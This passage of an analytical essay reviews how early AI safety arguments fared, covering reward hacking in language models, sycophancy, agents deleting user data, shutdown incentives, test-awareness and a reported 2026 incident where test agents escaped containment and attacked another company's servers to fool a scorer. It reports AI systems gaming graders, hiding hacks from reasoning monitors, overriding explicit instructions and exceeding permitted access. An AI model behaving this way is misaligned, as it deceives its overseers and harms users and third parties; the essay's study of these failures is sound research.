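Reward hacking needs only a measure that differs from the goal and a process that searches for high values of the measure. The boat race shows how the two combine. Suppose a player spends a share *r* of the time racing and a share *c* circling in the lagoon. If pure racing earns 100 points, pure circling earns 120, so:

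score = 100*r* + 120*c*, while the goal = *r*

A player who divides the time equally between racing and circling scores 110 and achieves 0.5 of the goal. Moving a tenth of the total time from racing to circling raises the score to 112 but lowers the fraction of the goal achieved to 0.4. Training that responds only to the score will keep shifting time from racing to circling until no racing is left.

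A 2022 theorem in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* generalises this point. Two reward functions are "unhackable" if a change in behaviour that raises one never lowers the other. If an agent can mix behaviours in any proportion, as in the example, no imperfect measure of a goal forms an unhackable pair with it, apart from trivial cases such as a measure that never varies. The theorem proves that some change in behaviour would raise the measure and lower the true reward, but it does not show that training will find that change. An agent not skilled enough to reach the lagoon would have kept racing. More capable systems find more of these changes, which is why the 2016 argument predicted that the problem would grow.

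Language models meet both conditions. Developers train them to produce answers that human raters prefer, but ratings measure quality imperfectly. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train "reasoning" models on mathematics and programming tasks that a computer can mark, though code can pass every test and still be wrong.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models directly on text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid puzzles published in 2017. Some of the puzzles have a visible reward and a hidden score that measures what the designer wanted. In a miniature boat race, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off a single arrow tile to collect the tile's reward. Its hidden score was 12.66, out of a maximum of roughly 45. A Chinese model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps and reached the maximum.

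These results resemble the 2016 boat example less than they seem to. The prompts did not tell the models what the goal was, and GPT-5-mini's loop earned only 9.43 visible points out of about 50, whereas the boat outscored people. Çağatan and Zhao provide better evidence from training experiments. They trained small open models on the visible reward alone, and that reward rose while the hidden score failed to improve or got worse. The models could already find a fairly good strategy at the start, and they settled on it before trying the safe one.

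### How often it happens

METR, an organisation that tests how well AI agents carry out long tasks, measured reward hacking in leading models. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) concentrated on o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. It wrote code that looked up and returned the grader's precomputed answer. The code also interfered with the timing, so the program seemed to run almost infinitely fast.

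The model o3 hacked its reward in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in about 30 per cent of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it did so in every run. METR suggested that seeing the whole scoring program might have prompted o3 to look for ways around it. The tests had not caught every case, so the true rates may be higher. Human testers had a cash incentive to score well on the same tasks, and METR knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way.

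Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, looked beyond programming. In one of their eight settings, a model answers customers' questions and has to send each customer a link for rating the conversation. A model games its rating if it leaves the link out more often for angry customers than for friendly ones. Every leading model they tested exploited its instructions in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most, and Anthropic's Claude models did so least.

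Their comparison of models before and after training comes closest to a direct test of the 2016 argument. They used four pairs of open models, in which developers had made the second model from the first mainly by reinforcement learning. The second model had a higher rate of gaming in every pair, by 32 to 170 per cent. The rate rose by an average of 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others, which fits the argument, since developers train these models heavily on code. Part of the increase, however, occurred because some of the earlier models could not get far enough into the harder tasks to exploit them.

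Later models found new ways to exploit badly specified goals. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, describes two examples from Claude Mythos Preview. When asked to speed up some training code, the model moved the work into an untimed part of the program. In a forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on them.

METR warned in 2025 that the obvious remedy, monitoring models and penalising them for hacking, could teach them to hack less openly. Google later produced this effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning. Words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less common, but the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

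Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and was not used in any product. Signs of hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26 per cent. In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning it.

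If hacks rose in line with those signs, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted telltale words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

### Flattery and human ratings

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and praise their bad ideas. Researchers call this sycophancy. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signals that limited flattery.

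Sycophancy closely matches the example of the robot whose user looks pleased on entering the room. People like praise, so a quick rating rewards it, while several hours of scrutiny might not. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues treat sycophancy as a well-documented form of gaming, and Çağatan and Zhao cite OpenAI's chat models as evidence that reward hacking has persisted. Sycophancy is also an oversight problem. Amodei and colleagues had written that quick substitutes for careful judgment would make reward hacking worse, so they expected the two problems to overlap.

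Human feedback was also one of the remedies Clark and Amodei had proposed for the boat's behavior. It would probably have worked, because anyone watching could see that the boat was going in circles. It works much less well when the rater cannot see the fault or enjoys it. METR found that even in programming, where a computer can score the result, a specialist often has to read the code carefully to tell a clever improvement from a cheat.

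### Deleted data

Side effects became a practical problem once people gave software agents access to their files. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit when the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than a thousand companies. Lemkin had told it to make no changes without permission. The same month, Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, destroyed a user's files while reorganising them. It did not detect that its command to create a new folder had failed, and as it moved the files one by one, each overwrote the last.

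Both cases involve the kind of damage that Amodei and colleagues had in mind, but the causes match only partly. Their robot breaks the vase because its objective doesn't mention the vase, whereas Lemkin had explicitly forbidden the change that the agent made. Gemini CLI was wrong about what was on the disk, so its accident is closer to those that Amodei and colleagues attributed to a system's mistaken beliefs than to those they attributed to a bad objective.

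*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) had called avoiding such damage through "common sense" a realistic goal for the AI of its day. Language models have since acquired much of that common sense, and most could explain why nobody should delete a live database, but they don't always act on it. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, which requires no common sense from the agent. Amodei and colleagues had suggested something similar in 2016, that a robot should not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it had no plans to use the water. They had in mind a penalty during training, though, and engineers have found it simpler to restrict the agent's access.

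Nobody knows how often agents destroy data. Users publicise disasters but have no reason to write about the thousands of sessions in which nothing went wrong, so a handful of stories is not enough to estimate the rate.

### Exploration and unfamiliar conditions

Safe exploration has mattered less than its place on Amodei and colleagues' list suggested. A language model first learns from text, so it can learn about dangers without encountering them, and it does most of its trial and error in test environments where deleting a file harms nobody. Amodei and colleagues had suggested demonstrations and simulators as ways to address the problem, but they did not foresee how much these would help. On one of the 2017 grid puzzles, which tests whether an agent can cross an island without falling into the water, all four models that Çağatan and Zhao tested came close to a perfect score without any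 practice.

There are two reasons not to dismiss the problem. First, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) applies the term to carmakers that gather training data on public roads, and counts the fatal Tesla and Uber crashes of 2016 and 2018 as examples. This stretches the idea, since neither car was trying a risky manoeuvre to learn from it, but the companies were putting other people at risk while they learned. The second, more recent reason is that trial and error in a test environment is safe only while the agent stays inside, and by late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that agents had escaped.

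Distributional shift was already common in 2016 and still is. Raji and Dobbe describe a case at the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, which spent $62 million over five years on a cancer adviser built on IBM's Watson. The system learned from guidelines and journal articles because privacy law prevented it from using patient records. In 2018 a new drug changed the treatment of some lung cancers after a trial with 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their guidelines, but Watson's advice did not change because its method gave too little weight to four cases.

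Language models still have trouble in unfamiliar conditions. In a puzzle where the position of some lava changes, the four models scored between about −55 and −7, where the maximum was about 40. GPT-5-mini sometimes walked into the lava because it misjudged where the gap was. None of the models had practised on the original layout, so the scores are better evidence that the models are generally unreliable than that they lost a skill when conditions changed.

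### What the toy cases could not show

Amodei and colleagues did not rank the five problems, so the last column below shows how important each has proved relative to the others.

| Problem | Occurrence | Mechanism | Timing | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Yes | Yes | No date given, but grew with capability as expected | Highest of the five |
| Scalable oversight | Yes | Yes | No date given | High |
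| Distributional shift | Yes | Yes | Already present in 2016 | High |
| Negative side effects | Yes | Partly | No date given | Still open, since the rate is unknown |
| Safe exploration | Partly | Partly | No date given | Lowest so far |

A single boat going in circles proves that reward hacking can happen, but not how often. Later measurements of o3's reward hacking rate ranged from under 1 per cent to 100 per cent, depending on the task. A company deciding whether to trust an agent with its code needs those figures, and nobody could have derived them from the 2016 argument.

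The toy cases gave no guide to severity either. METR described the cheating it had seen as relatively benign, because anyone who ran the code would usually notice that it did not work. It worried more that rewarding cheating during training might favour models that are willing to deceive people. There is some evidence that training on minor cheating can lead to worse cheating. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that a model trained on hacks that did little harm then hacked much more on more serious tasks.

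The biggest surprise was that an agent could know the user didn't want a trick and still use it. The boat-racing agent had no idea what a race was, so its behaviour looked like a misunderstanding that common sense would cure. But when METR asked o3 whether the graphics-chip trick was what the user intended, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference on the task METR chose for the test. It still hacked in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt presented the work as help for scientists with real consequences, although METR admitted that the scenario looked contrived. The 2016 researchers were right about why hacking is rewarded, but their hope that a better grasp of the goal would prevent it has held up poorly.

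### The organisational objection

Raji and Dobbe object that real accidents seldom look like the ones in the 2016 list. They compared three of the five problems with actual cases and found that investigators put much of the blame on people and companies. In the Uber crash, the safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review these drivers' behavior but rarely did, and federal investigators named the company's "inadequate safety culture" as the cause. In the Tesla crash, the override worked and the driver could have taken over at any moment, but the driver had come to rely on the car and was not ready to do so.

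They also question the phrase "side effects", which suggests that the harm surprised the designers. Netflix published customers' viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations, and dropped a planned second contest only after a privacy lawsuit. Raji and Dobbe argue that companies often know who a system will harm and build it anyway. Changing the objective would not help in those cases, because the system is doing what its owner wants. Dobbe renewed the criticism in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report, which is a scientific review backed by many governments.

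Amodei and colleagues had argued that a general remedy for bad objectives would be worth having, because the same causes, such as goals that a system can observe only in part, turn up in many different tasks. They were anticipating a related objection, that bad objectives only show the incompetence of particular designers. They added that no such remedy would replace thorough testing or careful thought about each system.

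This reply has held up for reward hacking. METR found the problem in models from several developers, all of which lose money when their products cheat customers. A better safety culture might have caught more of the hacks, but it would not have produced a perfect measure of good code. Reward hacking is also one of the two problems that Raji and Dobbe did not examine. Their criticism is much stronger for the cars, where the technical weakness was familiar and the companies had not guarded against it.

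The 2025 cases need both explanations. Ratings explain why GPT-4o began flattering users, but some of OpenAI's testers had felt before the release that its behaviour was slightly off, and the company went ahead because the test figures looked good. The Replit agent ignored an instruction, but Replit had also built the product so that the agent could reach a customer's live data. A company can quickly restrict an agent's access, but nobody yet knows how to write a reward without loopholes.

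## Theoretical arguments about very capable systems

Amodei and colleagues left superintelligence out because they wanted problems they could test. Other researchers reasoned about it anyway, and asked how a very capable system would behave whatever its goal. Four of their arguments were current between 2015 and 2019:

- almost any goal gives a system reason to gain access and avoid shutdown;
- a system may behave well only while people are testing it;
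- AI that does AI research may speed itself up;
- people may lose control gradually, without any single disaster.

The most serious test of the first argument came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into another company's servers. They sought access much as the argument predicts, but showed little sign of self-preservation. The other three arguments remain unresolved, although some of what each predicts has begun to appear.

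### Why different goals could lead to the same behaviour

Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, trace the first argument to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. He proposed that any system pursuing a goal would develop "drives" unrelated to the goal itself, such as protecting itself, acquiring resources and resisting changes to its goal. Nick Bostrom later called this pattern instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is something a system pursues because it helps with something else, as a traveller wants money for a ticket. The argument has four steps:

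1. A capable system chooses its actions by how well they serve its goal.
2. Greater intelligence does not bring better goals. Bostrom called this the orthogonality thesis.
3. Computers, money and information help with nearly every goal, and a system cannot pursue any goal once someone has switched it off.
4. A system that can work this out will therefore seek access and avoid shutdown, unless its designers have counteracted the tendency.

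Bostrom's best-known illustration is a superintelligent system that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and turns the whole Earth into a factory. Setting a limit does not solve the problem, because a system told to make one million paperclips and then stop can never be completely sure of its count, so it has a reason to keep building machines to count them again.

The case for avoiding shutdown can be put in numbers. Suppose an agent's task is worth *v* if the agent keeps running, its operators will shut it down with probability *q*, and its designers have assigned a value *s* to being shut down. If it leaves the off switch alone, it can expect (1 − *q*)*v* + *qs*. If it disables the switch, it can expect *v*. Therefore:

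gain from disabling the switch = *q* × (*v* − *s*)

With *v* = 0.9, *q* = 0.1 and *s* = 0, the gain is 0.09. The agent has a reason to disable the switch unless doing so reduces its payoff by more than 0.09 in some other way.

Designers could raise *s*, but if it exceeds *v*, the agent has a reason to get itself shut down. Nate Soares and colleagues showed that making the two equal encourages recklessness. Suppose a safe plan is worth 0.9, and a gamble is worth 1.5 half the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble averages 0.75, so the agent should prefer the safe plan. But if it can force a shutdown worth 0.9 whenever the gamble fails, the gamble averages (1.5 + 0.9) / 2 = 1.2, which is more than the safe plan is worth.

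The first step is the easiest to challenge. Burden and colleagues point out that people do not consistently maximise anything, so human-level intelligence evidently does not require it. Under the formula, the incentive may also be tiny if shutdown is unlikely or resisting it has large downsides. Omohundro expected the drives only where designers had not counteracted them, so a well-behaved system does not refute the argument.

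### Overpopulation on Mars

Many critics thought the argument was premature, whether or not it was sound. The most famous example is Andrew Ng's comparison of such concerns to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ng also thought the future was too uncertain for these concerns to be useful, and preferred better-defined problems. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects many other examples. In 2015 the computer scientist Michael Littman compared work on specific safety mechanisms to designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars. In 2019 the safety researcher Rohin Shah gave a 90 per cent chance that things would go well by default. Shah expected AI systems to fail in smaller ways before they failed catastrophically, and developers to learn from those failures.

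In a reply to Ng that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, Stuart Russell said that nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies were already spending heavily on more capable AI. He thought a better comparison was a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

Ng's comparison has aged badly. Eleven years later, keeping a model inside its test environment was a routine engineering task, and OpenAI had failed at it. Littman's comparison has held up better. Research on shutdown buttons assumes that designers choose the numbers a system assigns to each outcome, but nobody writes such numbers into a language model. In 2026 developers relied mainly on isolation, monitoring and further training, which use little of that mathematics. Events in July 2026 also tested Shah's expectation that developers would learn from small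 failures.

### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, built from real security flaws, that measures whether a model can turn a reported flaw into a working attack. The company had turned off the guardrails that normally block such work because it wanted to measure the models' full ability, as Willison (2026) stressed in an early account, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. Two models took part in the attack on Hugging Face: GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, which was responsible for most of it.

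OpenAI's technical report says the agents got around the barrier to the internet from 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Several parties were affected:

- **Hugging Face.** Agents ran their own code on 41 of its servers, reached credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. The company found no evidence that they had altered its public models.
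- **Users of other services.** Agents used login credentials that people had accidentally left exposed on the internet. They also entered a system belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and an account on another service that OpenAI did not name.
- **OpenAI itself.** Agents read 956 stored secrets on its internal systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI said its customers' data was unaffected.

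Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

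Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face in the hope of learning how to fool an automated scorer. Early news reports had said the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's answers, but they had already found a way to work those out. They expected the scorer to read their records and reject any answer they had got by cheating. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting their answers.

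OpenAI had several warnings. In late May one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff on call decided the test could continue. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the affected service offline, fixed the flaw it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents found another way out the next day.

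Shah had presumed that developers would learn from small failures and "not just hack around it and fix it and redeploy it". In early July, OpenAI did almost exactly what he had presumed developers would not do. It made deeper changes only after its agents had attacked another company, when it stopped all work on the research model and began monitoring the written reasoning of far more agents. Shah was right that a limited failure would come before any catastrophe, but he was too optimistic about how small a failure developers would learn from.

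### Confirmation or containment failure

Some people saw the attack as confirming the theory. Zvi Mowshowitz called it "exactly what has been predicted", on more levels than had seemed possible, in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026). Fortune (2026) also linked it to years of warnings from safety researchers.

There is good evidence for this reading. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 66 as seeking credentials or shared infrastructure more broadly. Nobody at OpenAI had given them either goal. One agent that had been directing many others seemed to stop pursuing Hugging Face when they found nothing useful there, as one would expect if access was only a means to an end.

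The agents also knew that the attack was outside their task. "However task impossible, peers doing it," one wrote. "We should continue." The researchers scanned about 1,300 transcripts and found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that did.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of Surrey, said in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that the system had cheated at its assigned task and had "not gone rogue". In the same article, Stephen Casper of Harvard said OpenAI appeared to have isolated and monitored the test poorly.

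OpenAI's own experiments partly support this view. Adding the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The test also included tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Each was about 47 times as likely to come up as a task outside this group. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the subjects it examines to explain the incident.

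Poor containment explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task. Even a hundredfold reduction would leave seven of the 700 attackers. This calculation may overstate the danger, because many agents joined only after others had shown them how, but a few agents made the main discoveries.

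Axios reported that in the weeks after OpenAI's incident, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests before release. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers said that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents became more capable.

The theory did not fully explain why the agents sought access. In Omohundro's argument, a system works out that access is useful. OpenAI found a simpler cause, which was that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for breaking out of their assigned limits. Over one training run, agents increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch. The two explanations are compatible, because training rewards this habit across many tasks only if access helps with many tasks. But OpenAI's explanation suggests a remedy, which is to stop rewarding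 the habit.

The prediction about self-preservation held up less well. Several agents crashed or ended their own runs in experiments that could help only other agents. Omohundro had written that losing one copy of a system matters less when many are running, but he still expected copies to protect themselves. These sacrifices are weak evidence against him, because many of the agents had little working time left or expected the scorer to fail them anyway.

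An important limitation of all these findings is that Wijk and colleagues had too many transcripts to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse them. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. They also did not check the classification of the 100 agents in detail.

### Good behaviour under test

Hubinger and colleagues gave the second argument its standard form in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They considered a model that came to pursue a different goal from the one its developers were training it for. If the model knew enough about what the developers wanted, it could appear more aligned with their goal than it was. Hubinger and colleagues called this deceptive alignment.

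For a model to have a reason to deceive in this way, it must:

- care about what happens after the current round of training;
- understand that training will change it if it behaves badly;
- expect that pressure to end, for example when the company releases it.

Good behaviour in a test would then say little about behaviour afterwards.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face do not fit the description of deceptive alignment well. Many looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small trials of a method for doing so. But they discussed this openly in their reasoning, and they were almost always trying to deceive the automated scorer, very rarely a person. They also behaved badly in a test, and OpenAI's experiments suggest that they would have behaved better with its product safeguards in place, whereas deceptive alignment predicts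 better behaviour in tests than in deployment.

The evidence that models can recognise a test is stronger. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's own tests in a deliberately weakened environment, the model used credentials or files from outside the environment in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5.

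The lower figure could mean that the model is better at staying within limits, or only that it is better at detecting tests. The two percentages come from different tests, but suppose both applied to a single test of 1,000 scenarios. The model would have broken the rules in 31 scenarios and not suspected a test in 40. If all 31 violations were among those 40, the model would have broken the rules in 78 per cent of the scenarios where it did not suspect a test. If none were, that rate would be zero. The overall rate would be 3.1 per cent in either case.

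A comparison with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 is mildly reassuring. Opus 5.5 broke the limits in 3.3 per cent of scenarios, almost as rarely as Mythos 5.2, although Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected a test. A low rate therefore probably does not require strong suspicion. Anthropic said that the suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. Mythos 5.2 can clearly recognise a test, which is one ingredient of deceptive alignment, but these results do not show that it has a hidden goal.

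### AI that speeds up AI research

The third argument dates from the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. The writer Vernor Vinge took up the idea in 1993 and warned of human extinction. The futurist Ray Kurzweil was optimistic and predicted that the turning point would come in 2045.

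Better machines do not guarantee an explosion, because further progress may also become harder. Suppose each generation of AI speeds up research by a factor *s*, while the next generation takes *h* times as much work. Then:

time for the next generation = time for the last one × *h* / *s*

If the first generation takes 12 months, *s* = 2 and *h* = 1.5, the next generation takes 9 months and the one after that 6.75. The total stays below 48 months however many generations there are, so progress explodes, at least until something else limits it. But if *h* = 2.5, the next two generations take 15 months and almost 19, and progress slows down even though AI keeps making researchers faster. The argument therefore depends on whether *s* is larger than *h*, which we cannot determine from Good's reasoning.

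Google DeepMind gave two rather different accounts of this in autumn 2026. In October, it found no significant speed-up in its own progress, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal index of capability had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

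In an interview the following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. He used the term to mean AI helping to build its successors (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026).

Both statements could be true. If *s* and *h* are about equal, AI does a growing share of the work while progress stays steady, and progress would have slowed without AI. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing a change since October. But the October report deserves more weight because it rested on measurements, while the interview gave a company leader's judgment about the company's own products. Neither source describes an intelligence explosion. Good's argument has not been fully tested, because no existing machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity.

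### Gradual loss of control

In *What failure looks like* (March 2019), Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, described two ways people could lose control. Both were less dramatic than a powerful, malicious machine taking its creators by surprise, which he thought was probably not how catastrophe would begin.

In the first, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure. For example, reported crime is easier to measure than actual crime, and stated satisfaction is easier to measure than how well a person's life is going. As AI systems improve these measures, decisions drift away from what people care about, and society finds it harder to notice or correct the drift.

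In the second scenario, training favours patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence, as competition does in economies and ecosystems. Such patterns may be useful for years and then cause a sudden breakdown.

In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Christiano explained why people might not reverse course. He imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI "employees". In his scenario, the systems doing almost all the world's work would not want anyone to undo the change, and people could no longer force them to allow it.

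The first steps of both stories have happened. Chatbots flattered their users because developers had rewarded good ratings. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply during the training that led to the Hugging Face attack, because some of that training had rewarded improvised cooperation. But OpenAI could still shut down the research model within days of discovering what it had done. Christiano's account requires such reversals to become impractical or impossible, which had not happened by December 2026.

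### What the theorists missed

Early writers put much effort into asking whether a superhuman AI could escape from confinement and reach the internet. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, a forum post, argues that they overlooked a more ordinary possibility, in which companies release gradually improving assistants for profit and connect them to the internet themselves. Safety tests might then reveal dangers without anyone being obliged to slow down.

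In 2015, according to one reader, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy discussed the commercial incentive to keep deploying more sophisticated systems, but most people in the debate did not take up their point. Confinement still turned out to matter, because developers now test their strongest models in isolation before releasing them.

The theorists also pictured a machine that had a precisely stated goal and might follow its instructions literally because it lacked human common sense. But language models learn from human writing and usually interpret instructions as people intend them. This had some effect in July 2026, when one agent refused to join the attack because it was malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private data set from somebody else's account, calling it social engineering, and the agent that had suggested the plan complied.

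But such objections rarely changed what the agents did. The theorists expected too much trouble from machines that misunderstand people, but they were right that better understanding would not remove the danger, as the orthogonality thesis implies.

| Argument | Occurrence | Mechanism | Timing | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems will seek access | Yes | Partly, since training had rewarded it | No date given | Still open |
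| Systems will avoid shutdown | Still open | Still open | No date given | Still open |
| Systems will behave well only under test | Still open | Partly, since models recognise tests | No date given | Still open |
| AI research will speed itself up | Still open | Partly, since AI does much of the work | No common date | Still open |
| People will lose control gradually | Still open | Partly, in its first steps | No date given | Still open |

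Rank is open throughout because the arguments concern catastrophe, and none has happened so far.

In 2019 Christiano said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* that the failure to align AI made the future perhaps 10 per cent worse on average, and added that he had made the number up. He sounded much more alarmed in November 2026, when he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). The two statements measure different things, and his views may have changed less than the contrast suggests, because he also said in 2019 that the figure would be higher if advanced AI came soon.

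The new forecast runs to November 2029. Three years without a takeover would count against it, but how much depends on what Christiano meant by "high". It would favour a critic who had said 1 per cent by a factor of about five if "high" meant 80 per cent, but by a factor of only 1.4 if it meant 30 per cent.

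## Expert workshops on deliberate misuse

Some experts asked what criminals, terrorists and governments would do with AI systems that worked exactly as intended, while the theorists asked what a very capable system might do even if nobody wanted it to cause harm. The best-known report on misuse, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. It argued that AI would make skilled work cheap for attackers, and that attacks would therefore multiply.

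That argument has held up well, and so have most of the scenarios the group drew from it. The group was worse at judging which scenarios would hurt people most. It worried about forged videos of politicians when most forgers were making pornography, and it barely considered biological weapons.

### How the 2018 report was made

Miles Brundage of Oxford and Shahar Avin of Cambridge chaired the workshop. Its 36 listed participants were specialists in AI safety, drones, computer security, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. On the first day they heard background talks, then split into groups to discuss possible attacks and defences. A smaller group met the next day and voted on which countermeasures looked useful and practical. Twenty-six authors, some of whom had not attended, published the final report a year later and admitted that they still disagreed about a great deal.

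They considered only technology that already existed, at least as a demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years. They also left out accidents, unemployment and races between well-meaning rivals. Their main scenarios fell into three areas:

- **Digital security.** Software writes a different phishing message for each victim, imitates voices, finds flaws in programs and breaks into networks.
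- **Physical security.** Terrorists load explosives onto commercial drones or service robots, and one person can attack with many machines at once.
- **Political security.** Governments automate surveillance, forgers make videos of leaders saying things they never said, and campaigns send each voter a tailored falsehood.

Brundage and colleagues warned that these were "not intended to be definitive forecasts", and they attached no probabilities. The period covered also varied between accounts. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *How to respond to the potential malicious uses of artificial intelligence?* (2019), a follow-up by one of the authors, repeated the report's five-year horizon, but the University of Cambridge's press release, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, gave the period as "the coming decade". Something that first happened in 2025 would therefore fall outside the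 report's period but within the press release's.

### The cost argument

The group's favourite example was phishing, in which a criminal poses as someone trustworthy to get money or passwords. In ordinary phishing, the attacker sends one crude message to millions of people and very rarely succeeds. In spear phishing, the attacker researches a single victim and writes a message that could plausibly come from a friend or colleague. This succeeds much more often but takes hours of skilled work, so attackers have to save it for valuable targets.

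If software can do the research and the writing, three things follow. More people can afford to attack, existing attackers can attack more often, and victims who were previously not worth the trouble become worth it. A simple formula shows the last effect. If an attack costs *c*, succeeds with probability *p* and brings in *v* when it succeeds, it pays only when:

*p* × *v* > *c*, or *v* > *c* / *p*

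Suppose a tailored message costs $60 to prepare and works 5 per cent of the time. To profit on average, the attacker needs victims who will each lose more than $60 / 0.05 = $1,200. If AI cuts the cost to 60 cents, that threshold falls to $12.

The real fall is likely to be smaller, because skilled labour is only part of the cost. If $10 of the $60 goes on servers and on moving stolen money without getting caught, AI can reduce only the other $50. Even if that part falls to 50 cents, the total is still $10.50, and the smallest loss that makes an attack worthwhile is $210. Cheaper skilled labour therefore increases attacks only until another cost becomes the limit. Brundage and colleagues saw this with drones. An attacker also needs explosives, which developed countries control fairly effectively.

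They also expected attacks to change in character. AI would allow some attacks that people could not carry out themselves, such as steering every drone in a large swarm. It would also make attackers harder to identify and put them at a greater distance from their victims, which might weaken the attackers' inhibitions. Defenders would get cheap skilled labour too, as they already had with spam filters. The authors did not claim to know whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the long run.

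### Automated hacking

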